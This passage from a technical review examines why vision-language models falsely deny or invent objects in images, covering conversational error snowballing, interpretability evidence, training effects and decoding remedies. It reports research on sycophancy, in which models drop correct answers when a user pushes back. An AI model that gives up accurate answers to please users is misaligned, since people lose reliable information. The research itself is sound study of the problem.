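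Han and colleagues used the contradictions to train the model. It wrote three descriptions of each image, checked each one with short questions, and learned to prefer descriptions with fewer "no" answers. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing invented objects fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while coverage of the real objects fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. LLaVA-NeXT lost more coverage, from 63.1% to 59.7%. A description that leaves out an object can't get a "no" for that object, so this training could encourage omissions. A wrong "no" during the check would also penalise a description for correctly mentioning an object.

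### Why the same model defends one answer and corrects another

Short questions are easier for models than long descriptions because a yes/no question directs the model to one object, while a long description gives it many chances to add things that usually belong in such a scene. This helps explain why LLaVA-1.5 describes a dining table that isn't in the image, then correctly answers that there isn't one when asked.

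But question length can't explain why it sometimes repeats the mistake. MMHalSnowball also has short questions about single objects, such as "Is there a tree in this image?", and the same 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 82% correct to 1% after the false description. The important difference is that Han and colleagues sent each short question with the image alone, so the model's earlier description couldn't affect its answer. Its "no" is evidence of what it can read from the image, not of whether it would correct an earlier mistake.

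The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT wrote the descriptions in one experiment and the model wrote them in the other. A direct test would keep LLaVA-1.5's own description in view for half of the short questions and remove it for the rest. In a small, similar trial by Zhong and colleagues, most answers repeated the model's own error when the description stayed in view.

The source of a claim also affects how models respond to it, but the effect varies by model. Lyu and colleagues found that moving a false sentence from a model's reasoning to the user's prompt made some open models better at rejecting it and others worse. When a user challenged an earlier answer, Grok kept its answer, whereas Claude changed its answer more often. These studies use different images, questions and models, so we can't tell from their rates whether a user, a caption or the model's own reply is the most misleading.

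### Asking again without the conversation

The simplest remedy is to send the image and the question again in a new conversation. In MMHalSnowball's "question alone" condition, which does this, LLaVA-1.5 scored 71%, compared with 15% when the conversation included a false description of the image. Keeping the false description but telling the model to answer from the image did not help, as accuracy fell from 15.0% to 13.4%.

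Dropping the history also discards what is correct in it, and a true description had raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 89%. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried a compromise that computes the model's scores for each possible next token both with and without the history, then blends them:

blended score = α × score without history + (1 − α) × score with history

α = min(β × τ, 1)

Here τ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the image changes the model's answer when there is no history. If the image changes the answer a lot, α is large and the history counts for less. β sets the overall strength.

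To check that the model could still use the conversation, the researchers hid a six-digit number in the earlier reply and asked the model to pick it from three options.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Correct after the false description | Correct on the hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 15.0% | 92.8% |
| Blending, β = 2 | 32.8% | 91.5% |
| Blending, β = 3 | 41.3% | 87.4% |
| β = 3 with a measure that favours the image more | 59.4% | 49.9% |

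The gain at β = 2 is real, but most of the errors remain. Bringing the model close to the 71% score for the question alone removes much of its ability to use the conversation.

On MM-Snowball, the same blending raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 only from 3.15% to 3.30%. Jiang and colleagues added a second step that feeds image information back into the model's middle layers when the model is uncertain. Together, the two steps raised accuracy to 3.50%, or seven more correct answers in 2,000 conversations than with no remedy. A likely reason for the small gains is that the later questions contain the false assumption or refer back to it, so removing the history doesn't remove the error. Someone who asks again needs a neutral question that makes sense on its own, such as "What animal is in the picture?"

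Asking again can also help when a user disputes a judgment. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, had 13 models judge whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then disagreed with them. One remedy was to get a new judgment from the image, without the conversation. This substantially reduced how often models changed their answers, but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning tied to the image reduced it more, from 27% to 0.7% on one set of pictures. The study tested moral judgments, not reports of visible objects, and its measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

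Asking about the image in a new conversation can remove only the influence of earlier turns on a false denial. GPT-5 denied that out-of-place objects were present in ORIC images without any earlier exchange, so those denials could not have come from repeating a previous answer.

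## Does the model register the feature that it denies?

A VLM that gets a visible feature wrong often still contains information about that feature, at least in the open models that researchers can inspect. It is much less certain that a model answering "no" has detected the object. The few measurements on wrong "no" answers come mostly from LLaVA-1.5, and the most striking one may only reflect a bias towards "yes" partway through that model's processing.

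### Three routes to the same "no"

A VLM could deny a spoon because its encoder lost the spoon, because its language model doesn't use what the encoder passed on, or because something else outweighs the evidence. A simplified formula separates these explanations:

score for "Yes" − score for "No" = w × e + b

Here e is the strength of the evidence for a spoon in the image tokens, w is how much the answer depends on that evidence, and b is the effect of everything else, such as the model's prior for what the scene contains. The model answers "no" if the result is negative. The numbers below are invented.

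| Explanation | e | w | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the spoon | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The language model doesn't use the evidence | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Something else outweighs the evidence | 3 | 1 | −4 | −1 |

The user sees the same "No" in each case, but the remedies differ. Better vision raises e, which helps if the evidence of the spoon was lost and perhaps if it was outweighed, but not if the language model doesn't use that evidence.

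Erasing the spoon from the photograph would help distinguish the cases. Setting e to 0 lowers the result in the bottom row from −1 to −4 but leaves the other two rows at −1. A fall in the probability of "Yes" would therefore show that the model had been using the spoon. Counting "yes" answers would not detect this fall, because the model answers "no" with or without the spoon. None of the studies below reports this test for wrong "no" answers; they examine the model's internals instead.

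### What the tools measure

An attention map shows which image tokens the model draws on. Each layer has several attention heads, which set their weights independently, and some of them reliably attend to the object named in the question. But a head could attend to a spoon and pass on only that the object is thin and shiny.

A probe is a simple classifier, like the one Sammani and colleagues trained to detect negation in CLIP's internal vectors. If a probe for spoons works on new pictures, the vectors contain information about spoons, but the model may not use that information.

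A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to count the boxes in a puzzle game from the vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Probes on the encoder's output were right 21% to 24% of the time. A probe on a middle layer of the language model was right 48% of the time, even before the model had any extra training. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have held information that the probe there couldn't read.

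The logit lens needs no extra classifier. A language model turns its last internal vector into a score for every token, and the lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

scores at layer k = W × norm(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the vector at layer k, norm rescales it, and W is the model's conversion table. The result suggests what the model would answer if it stopped at layer k. But the model never answers from that layer, so the top word may be a default rather than a conclusion.

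Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and check whether its answer changes. In activation patching, for example, they copy internal vectors from one run into another. If the answer stays the same, they may have changed the wrong place, and if it changes, the intervention may simply push every answer in the same direction.

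### The spoon in the attention map

In the spoon example, Si and colleagues found that the attention heads that locate objects concentrated on the spoon, even though LLaVA-1.5 answered "no". They conclude that the encoder had captured the spoon but the model had too little confidence in the evidence. They think fabrications instead occur when the model confidently mistakes one thing for another, such as part of a toilet for a sink.

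They then split each attention map into strongly and weakly attended regions and increased the attention to one of them at a time. Increasing it in the strongly attended regions pushed answers towards "yes", and increasing it in the weakly attended ones pushed them towards "no". Both shifts happened whether or not the object was in the image, and whether or not the original answer was right.

This result is a problem for their account of the spoon. Since the boost also produces "yes" for absent objects, a "yes" obtained that way doesn't show that the model had detected a real one. The experiment does show that attention can shift the answer in either direction.

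Si and colleagues also infer the model's low confidence, from the attention map and the effect of the boosts, rather than measuring it directly. They could have measured the probability the model assigned to "Yes" each time it wrongly answered "no". That probability would be near 50% if the model were uncertain and near zero if it were confident. The spoon is a single illustrative case, and both models in the study, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B, date from 2023.

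Their remedy provides better evidence. They noticed that the strongly attended tokens tend to cluster when the object is present and to scatter when it is absent. The remedy uses this pattern in three steps:

1. Take the 25% of image tokens with the most attention and find the centre of that group.
2. Raise attention slightly in a square around the centre, and record how the model's internal vectors change.
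3. Add four times that change to the vectors in the most important quarter of the attention heads.

If the spoon is there, the square covers the cluster and pushes the answer towards "yes". If it isn't, the square covers many weakly attended tokens and pushes towards "no".

Si and colleagues report accuracy and F1 on POPE, which are enough to calculate the rates that matter here. When half of the objects are present:

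presence recall = F1 × error rate / (1 − F1)

For unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial version, this is 0.8229 × 0.164 / 0.1771, or 76.2%, so the false-denial rate is 23.8%. The table compares the remedy with contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing their scores on the real image with their scores on a degraded one.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | False denials, popular | Fabrications, popular | False denials, adversarial | Fabrications, adversarial |
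|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.2% | 6.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| Contrastive decoding | 16.3% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| Remedy by Si and colleagues | 16.9% | 7.9% | 22.0% | 6.4% |

Contrastive decoding reduces false denials but at least doubles fabrications. Si and colleagues argue that the method works much like increasing the model's attention to image regions it already attends to strongly, which would make it answer "yes" more often whatever the image shows.

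Their own remedy does better, lowering both kinds of error on the adversarial version, which a general push towards "yes" couldn't do. This suggests that the layout of the model's attention contains some information about whether the object is there, and that the model doesn't fully use it when answering normally. When Si and colleagues boosted the strongly attended tokens directly, without finding their centre, accuracy on the adversarial version fell below that of the unmodified model.

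The gains are uneven. Fabrications rose slightly on the popular version, despite the paper's claim that the remedy avoids this. For Qwen-VL on the adversarial version, false denials stayed at about 22%, and the whole improvement came from fewer fabrications. The rates are also imprecise. All versions of POPE use the same questions about present objects, so the false-denial rate should be the same in each, but with the remedy it ranges from 17% to 22%.

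On other tests, the remedy reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 50.2% to 46.8%, while contrastive decoding raised it from 50.2% to 54.8%. MME, a broader benchmark, includes questions about whether an object exists in an image. On these questions, the remedy raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 185 to 190 and Qwen-VL's from 175 to 185. Contrastive decoding also raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 190 but lowered Qwen-VL's to 170.

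### Looking in the right place and still getting it wrong

Larger studies confirm the result of the spoon case, which rested on one attention map. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which people had marked the region that contains the answer. The deeper layers of several model families attended far more to that region than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. In one example, a model declines to answer although its deeper layers attend to the evidence in the picture.

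Liu and colleagues then darkened everything except the regions that received the most attention and asked again. On four tests of reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, the share of exactly right answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points for all eight models. Telling the models to attend to the evidence changed the score by less than one point.

They take this as a sign that the models had perceived the evidence without using it. But darkening the rest of the page also removes competing text, so the models may have read the important words properly only the second time. For four of the eight models, including the one that gained 11.1 points, the attention map came from Qwen2.5-VL because of a technical problem. The other four used their own attention maps and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

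### Can the encoder find the denied object?

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder directly. They gave the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong to CLIP, the source of its image encoder. CLIP scored how well each picture matched "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. In 83% of these cases, the score correctly indicated whether the object was present. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model mainly causes the errors.

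CLIP's 83% accuracy on LLaVA-1.5's errors is barely better than the roughly 82% that a program would score by always answering "present". The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 82% of those errors were wrong "no" answers. They also imply that CLIP classified the object as present in 98% of the cases where it was there and in about 85% of the cases where it wasn't. The absent objects were hard cases, since LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly reported them as present. Even so, because CLIP classified nearly every object as present, its accuracy is poor evidence that the encoder had detected the denied objects.

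Other tasks provide stronger evidence that language models fail to use what their encoders provide. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between images. The VLMs performed at nearly chance level, while the encoders did much better. The researchers also probed the visual information at every layer of the VLMs and found it about as accurate as in the encoder, so it had not been lost along the way. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual information.

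This fits the "not used" explanation well, but a model might handle presence differently from depth. Captions often name objects but rarely indicate which of two points is further away, so a language model gets much more training in finding spoons in image tokens than in reading depth from them.

### Blue bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open VLMs objects whose colours conflicted with expectation, such as a blue banana. They compared the cases in which a model favoured "blue" with those in which it favoured "yellow".

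Probes could read the colour equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the language model and above 0.99 by the middle. Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the model's right and wrong answers. If the encoder had lost the blue in the failed cases, the probes should have done worse on them.

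This is good evidence that the feature is not lost, at least when it is a large patch of colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements might partly reflect features that correlate with the colour. A small spoon on a crowded table is also harder for an encoder to capture than a banana that fills much of the picture.

They conclude that the models register the blue but answer with the color they expect. Part of their argument is that the gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" in the last layer predicts which models succeed, while the strength of the visual information doesn't. But the last layer's scores determine the answer, so that gap was bound to predict success.

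Their patching experiment gives better evidence that models use this information. They ran a model on the blue banana, replaced its internal vectors partway through with those from a run on a yellow banana, and let it continue. This changed between 60% and 84% of all answers from the seen colour to the expected one. In most models, replacing only the vectors at the image tokens had nearly the same effect, and replacing only those at the text tokens had almost no effect.

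So the models do use the colour in the image tokens when they answer correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether they also use it when they answer "yellow", because it only turned right answers into wrong ones. Attempts to correct wrong answers by pushing the vectors in early layers towards the unusual colour raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2, and most of the errors remained.

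### A "yes" behind the wrong "no"

Zhang (2026) provides the most direct measurements of false denials in *Encoded but Disconnected*, which applied the logit lens to 200 errors from each of three open models on the adversarial version of POPE. In LLaVA-1.5, 148 of the 200 errors were wrong "no" answers. In all 148, "yes" was the top word in at least one middle layer.

The other 52 errors make it doubtful that LLaVA-1.5 detected the object and then overrode that detection. In these errors the model wrongly answered "yes", and the paper's figures imply that "no" was the top word in a middle layer in only one of them. If the middle layers show "yes" whether or not the object is present, then "yes" is probably this model's default answer rather than something it learned from the picture. The analysis lacks a control for this, namely how often the same layers show "yes" when the model correctly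 answers "no".

POPE's faulty labels support the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5 answers "no" for about 24% of the objects listed as present, but 9.3% of the listed objects aren't in the photographs. Up to two in five of the denials counted as wrong could therefore be correct, yet the lens found a "yes" for all 148 denials.

Zhang reports the same pattern in the other two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, with fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" answers preceded by a "no" in the middle layers. But the paper's own counts give 43% for Qwen2.5-VL and 14% for InternVL3. If those counts are right, the middle layers match the correct answer somewhat more often in these models, and a "yes" there is more informative than it is in LLaVA-1.5.

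Zhang also added the scores from layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5 to its final scores. This turned 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers into "yes" and corrected none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Adding a fixed bonus to "yes" could have the same effect, and it would also make many correct "no" answers wrong. Zhang doesn't claim that the method improves overall accuracy.

### Readable information may not affect the answer

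The main objection to all the probe and lens results is that a model can contain information that doesn't influence what it writes. Zhang tested this by patching. When a model wrongly denied that an image showed a spoon, for example, Zhang copied in an internal vector from a run in which the model had correctly answered "no" about another picture, and checked whether the answer about the spoon became "yes". The answer changed in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 for InternVL3 at any single layer and position. Zhang concludes that the "yes" in the middle layers doesn't drive the final answer.

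This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied vector came from a run that ended in "no", so there is little reason to expect it to push another "no" towards "yes". Zhang chose such pairs so that a change couldn't simply be the other run's answer carried over. That precaution is sensible, but it also means that finding no change is unsurprising. It would be more informative to copy from runs with a correct "yes" as well and compare the results.

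Each of Zhang's patches also replaced the vector at only one position, while an object's visual information is spread over many image tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching only the last position changed 0% to 1% of answers about colour, even though patching every position changed most of them. Given that finding, one would expect Zhang's result even if the models relied heavily on the image.

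The effect of patching also depends on the layer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that patching at the last position of the prompt in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had little effect in the first half of the language model. Patching began to move the scores towards the correct answer around layers 21 to 23 of 36, and the effect more than tripled at layer 27. Zhang's search in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped three quarters of the way through the layers, about where the effect becomes large in the smaller model.

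Zhang found one exception. Patching a single attention head in InternVL3 changed 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. But random noise of the same size changed 7 of 50, so some of the effect may be due to disruption alone. The head's output didn't resemble "yes" or "no" either.

The objection still stands, though this test of it was weak. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, cite Zhang's result as a reason for caution about their own probes. They replaced photographs with black images and found that probes could tell the two apart with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. They had earlier treated this as a sign that models keep the relevant evidence but do not use it, and now claim only that the models register that the image is missing.

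They also corrected a larger mistake. Earlier versions of the paper reported that models registered the blank image but still invented an answer in 75.9% of cases; the corrected figure is 28.1%. The original scoring checked whether the model's own reply was more probable than a fixed refusal sentence. This is almost always true, even when the reply is itself a refusal, so the scoring counted 4,299 refusals as invented answers. Invented answers about blank images are fabrications rather than false denials, but the error shows how easily a scoring rule can make a model seem to register one thing and say another.

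### Are wrong denials hesitant?

Two other results bear on Si and colleagues' claim that models deny objects because they lack confidence. Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities LLaVA-1.5 gives its answers with those its language model gives from the question alone. Their measure of the difference, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged 0.28 for right answers and 0.11 for wrong ones. The image had therefore changed the probabilities less when the model answered wrongly.

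Ren and colleagues interpret this as the language prior taking over. In the formula above, though, it suggests that w × e was small, which would also happen if the encoder had lost the object. It fits less well with the idea that strong evidence was outweighed by something even stronger. The averages include both wrong "no" and wrong "yes" answers, but most of the errors on this test were wrong denials.

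Zhang's other experiment comes closer to testing hesitation. The prompt also told the model to say "yes" if there was any evidence of the object, even subtle evidence, or if it was in doubt. If most wrong denials were near toss-ups, this should have reversed most of them. It reversed 31 of 158 in Qwen2.5-VL and 19 of 89 in InternVL3, about a fifth in each. Some of the remaining denials were probably correct, given the errors in POPE's labels, and a model may not be able to act on its own doubt when told to. But low confidence that an instruction can overcome seems to explain only a minority of the denials in these two models.

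## What in training and decoding pushes a model towards "no"?

Several common training methods could make a VLM too ready to answer "no", but very little of the evidence measures false denials directly. The clearest result comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. One version made three families of models answer "no" more often. An early "no" in a response also makes later words likely to agree with it. Contrastive decoding, a popular remedy for invented objects, usually reduces false denials, but mainly by making the model answer "yes" more often whether or not the object is there.

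### Moving the threshold or telling objects apart

On a yes/no question, a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p(yes) / p(no)). The model normally answers "yes" if this difference is above zero, so zero is its threshold. The scores below are invented.

| | Yes-minus-no scores |
|---|---|
| Four present objects | −0.6, 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 |
| Four absent objects | −2.0, −1.0, −0.3, 0.4 |

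With the threshold at zero, the model denies a present object that scored −0.6 and fabricates an absent one that scored 0.4. Lowering the threshold to −0.8 corrects the denial, but the model then also fabricates the absent object that scored −0.3. Adding 0.8 to every score and leaving the threshold at zero would have the same effect.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate present objects from absent ones. If better vision raised the −0.6 score to +0.8 and left the other scores alone, the denial would disappear without creating a new fabrication. Moving the threshold can't do this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

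Training can change both the threshold and the discrimination. The table lists four possible causes of denials and the strength of the evidence for each. "Conjecture" means that the cause is plausible but the studies discussed here don't test it.

| Possible cause | Evidence on omissions or on how often models answer "no" | Evidence on false denials |
|---|---|---|
| The balance of "yes" and "no" in instruction data | Correlation | Conjecture |
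| Negative examples added to curb fabrication | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Preference training that penalises only invented objects | Experiment, for omissions | Conjecture |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer | Correlation, and one experiment that points the other way | Conjecture |

### The balance of "yes" and "no" in training data

Instruction data are the example questions and answers that teach a model to respond to users. If a model learns how common each answer is, Bayes' rule gives its score as:

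yes-minus-no score = visual evidence + ln(share of "yes" answers / share of "no" answers)

Suppose the visual evidence for a spoon is +1.0. If 80% of the training answers were "yes", the second term adds 1.4 and the score is 2.4. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it adds nothing. If only 20% were "yes", it subtracts 1.4, the score is −0.4 and the model says there is no spoon. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the training answers have changed only the threshold.

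Real instruction data often lean towards "yes". Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) report in *VAPR* that affirmative examples outnumber negative ones in the data used to train LLaVA-1.5. This is consistent with some models' tendency to agree with nearly every question, but it is only a correlation, and a lean towards "yes" would make false denials rarer.

LLaVA-1.5 also leans different ways on different tests. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, measured its yes-rate on versions of POPE in which half of the expected answers are "yes". The rate was 39.2% on COCO photographs with randomly chosen absent objects, and 54.0% on GQA photographs with absent objects chosen to fit the scene. Wrong labels explain part of the low COCO figure, since a model that made no mistakes would answer "yes" to only about 46% of those questions. But the model had the same training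 data in both tests, so the balance of answers in that data can't fully explain either figure.

Developers can add negative examples, such as questions about absent objects with the answer "no", to stop a model from agreeing with everything. By the formula above, too many of these examples would cause false denials. They could also improve discrimination if the absent objects are plausible, because the model then has to use the image to answer correctly. An experiment would train the same model on mixtures with different shares of negative examples and report presence recall for each.

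In the closest experiment described so far, the chest X-ray study by Kobayashi and colleagues, deleting true findings from training reports made a model omit more of them from the reports it wrote. Removing positive statements is not quite the same as adding negative answers. Adding negated captions to CLIP's training mainly addresses a different problem, which is how the model interprets the word "no".

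### Preference training

In preference training, each example has a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, minimises this loss:

loss = −ln σ(k × (gain for the preferred response − gain for the rejected response))

The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability before this training. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and k is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

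What the model learns depends on how developers choose the pairs. Suppose a photograph shows a plate and a spoon. One description mentions a plate, a spoon and a glass, and another mentions only a plate. If only invented objects count against a response, the second description wins. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the spoon as well as the glass.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) provides experimental evidence of this trade-off. Its method is based on CHAIR, the caption measure that ignores missed objects. Allowing training to move the model further from its starting point reduced invented objects further, but also slightly reduced coverage of real objects in every model tested. The self-consistency training described earlier also reduced LLaVA-NeXT's coverage somewhat. Both findings concern objects left out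 of descriptions rather than false denials.

Some tests of preference training can't detect false denials. Han and colleagues also tested their method on AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, and LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose from 83.3 to 94.1. The correct answer to all of those questions is "no", so a program that always answers "no" would get a perfect score. The gain could come from better discrimination, a shift towards "no" or both.

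POPE includes questions about objects that are present, so it can detect a harmful shift towards either "yes" or "no". Wadhawan and colleagues ran it on versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with six earlier preference methods. The original model scored 85.9. Three methods left the score almost unchanged, and the other three lowered it to 83.5, 79.8 and 78.9. False denials may plausibly have increased, since several of these methods aim to reduce invention, but a single score doesn't show how many errors are denials and how many are fabrications.

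Training on their own dataset, VaPR, penalises both kinds of error. They had GPT-4o edit correct responses to introduce a specific mistake while keeping nearly the same length and style. Half of the yes/no questions had "yes" as the correct answer and half had "no", so a wrong "no" was the rejected response as often as a wrong "yes".

Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models on 30,000 of these pairs and compared their answers before and after training on NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions. The original models favoured "yes". After training, they answered "yes" less often and began to favour "no", most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Training changed the yes-rate, but the experiment doesn't isolate which feature of the training was responsible.

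Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning. Overall scores improved, from 14.9 to 18.2 for the larger LLaVA. But if half of the correct answers are "yes", as the paired design implies, perfect perception would give a yes-rate of 50%. A model can fall below that only if its wrong "no" answers outnumber its wrong "yes" answers. The training therefore seems to have moved the threshold too far for some models, even though the yes/no pairs were balanced. The number of wrong "no" answers may still have fallen, because the models made fewer errors. Also, not every question is about whether something is present.

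### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning has a model try a task many times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. In a common version for thinking models, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response gets a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then uses this quantity:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

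If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a response says "there is no spoon" when a spoon is visible but reaches the right answer by luck, training therefore reinforces the false sentence as much as the rest.

This is a clear reason to expect models to read images carelessly, but the evidence that they do is weaker. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied three models trained partly or entirely with reinforcement learning. They interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two tests that depend heavily on vision, it ended more than two points below its peak.

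GPT-5 classified the wrong answers from one of these models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. Many of the misreadings disappeared if the model stopped early, but the measure counts a case as recoverable if the answer was right at any earlier point. A model that changes its guess several times will sometimes land on the right answer by chance.

The model's attention to the image also fell as the reasoning got longer. Showing the image again at intervals raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, experimental evidence that lack of access to the image contributes to the errors. Tian and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in the same models, so none of this shows that the reward caused the problem.

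Their remedy gives the model a higher reward for correctly judging true and false claims about the image at several points in its reasoning. Rejecting a true claim, which is close to a false denial, directly lowers the reward. The resulting model scored 2 to 4 points higher on average than strong competitors, though those scores combine all kinds of error.

Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that mainly rewards success can improve how a model reads images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four small environments, including a card game and a box-pushing puzzle, then asked it separate questions about the pictures, such as how many boxes there were. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points. Training on expert demonstrations of the same tasks didn't improve accuracy.

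Attention to the image tokens rose slightly during this training. Adding a fixed amount of attention to them in the untrained model reproduced part of the gain, so the extra attention was probably one cause. In these environments, a model that miscounts the boxes usually fails, so the reward indirectly trains perception to some extent. It does this much less with a multiple-choice question that a model can often guess. The difference between the two studies may therefore depend on the task as much as on the reward.

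### How an early "no" shapes what follows

Each token that a VLM writes depends on the image, the question and all the text so far, so an early "no" can turn a near tie into a firm denial. In a hypothetical example, a model shown an image of a spoon gives "No" a probability of 51% and "Yes" 49%. Once it has written "No", it might continue with "there is no spoon" 98% of the time, because English sentences that start with "No" rarely confirm the object. An early "yes" would lead to a firm confirmation just as easily.

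Long reasoning can strengthen an answer in the same way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested an extreme version with Qwen3-VL-8B and 200 questions involving mathematics and images. After the model had reasoned and answered, the researchers asked it to do so again several times, with all its earlier text still in its context.

Welch and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is zero when the probability is 100%. It was clearly below zero in the first round, then rose almost to zero after that round and stayed there. They report that the model became more likely to repeat itself but no more accurate. The questions weren't about whether objects were present, but a model that had written "No" could become nearly certain to repeat it in the same way.

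A second experiment gives better evidence of the cause. On 3,900 questions about photographs, Welch and colleagues deleted each mention of the final answer from the model's reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. They measured how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model had in view | How well probability separated right from wrong answers |
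|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Full reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer deleted | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens deleted | 0.21 |

The answer stayed fixed in the last three rows, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Having its own answer in the reasoning made the model more confident, whether the answer was right or wrong. Deletion had a much smaller effect on mathematics questions, where it raised the measure only from 0.12 to 0.20. The reasoning on these questions can lead to an answer without stating it.

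When a model answers "no" after a long argument, a high probability for that answer is therefore poor evidence that the object is absent. Welch and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times in separate runs and checking how often the answers agree. On the mathematics questions, agreement was a good guide to whether Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right (0.77), while the probability of its answer was useless (0.01). This check won't catch a denial that the model repeats in every run, as when leading models kept giving the usual number of legs for altered animals.

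### Repairing the final answer

If the reasoning has gone wrong, the image may still contain enough evidence to correct the final answer. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) found that in 34% of the multiple-choice questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after reasoning, it had settled on its wrong option halfway through its reasoning. Before any reasoning, the average probability was 28.5% for the correct option and 26.8% for the wrong one. After a quarter of the reasoning, it was 26.6% for the correct option and 28.5% for the wrong one.

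They then replaced the image with a blank, a blurred or an unrelated one, and kept the reasoning the same. The support that an option gets from the image is:

visual support = probability with the real image − average probability with the three replacements

By the end of the reasoning, this support was 7.4 points for the correct option and 1.5 points for the wrong one. The image still supported the correct option more, but the text outweighed it. Both numbers are small, and they are averages, so the image may have helped little in many cases.

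The repair leaves the reasoning as it is and changes only how the model writes the answer line:

1. Find the text most closely tied to the current answer, including mentions of the chosen option and the last sentence of the reasoning.
2. Find the quarter of the image tokens most relevant to the question, leaving out those that attract attention from all of the text.
3. Move a limited amount of attention from that text to those image tokens.
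4. Write the answer again.

This improved accuracy for all six models on all five tests, by 2.6 points on average. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected between 7% and 18% of the wrong answers and made between 1% and 3% of the right ones wrong. The improvement seems to come from better use of the image rather than a shifted threshold, since it corrected far more answers than it made wrong and most of the tests have no "yes" option to favour. But more than four in five errors remained. Fine-tuning models to recover from false sentences in their reasoning had a larger effect, though on errors that researchers had planted.

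### How contrastive decoding changes a "no"

Contrastive decoding runs the model on both the real image and a degraded one, then adjusts the score of every possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with image − α × score with degraded image

The constant α sets the strength of the subtraction. In visual contrastive decoding, the degraded image is the original with noise added. The noise is meant to hide the visual evidence and leave mostly the language prior, so subtracting the score from the noisy image should remove the prior's influence.

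The invented scores below are for "yes" minus "no", with α = 1.

| Object | With image | With degraded image | Adjusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.4 | Corrects a denial |
| Absent, and noise lowers the score a lot | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.4 | Creates a fabrication |
| Absent, and noise changes little | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Keeps a correct "no" |

For the object that is present, the calculation is 2 × (−0.4) − (−1.2) = 0.4. The method works as intended if noise lowers the score much more for present objects than for absent ones, as in the top and bottom rows. If noise lowers both scores by similar amounts, the method pushes both towards "yes".

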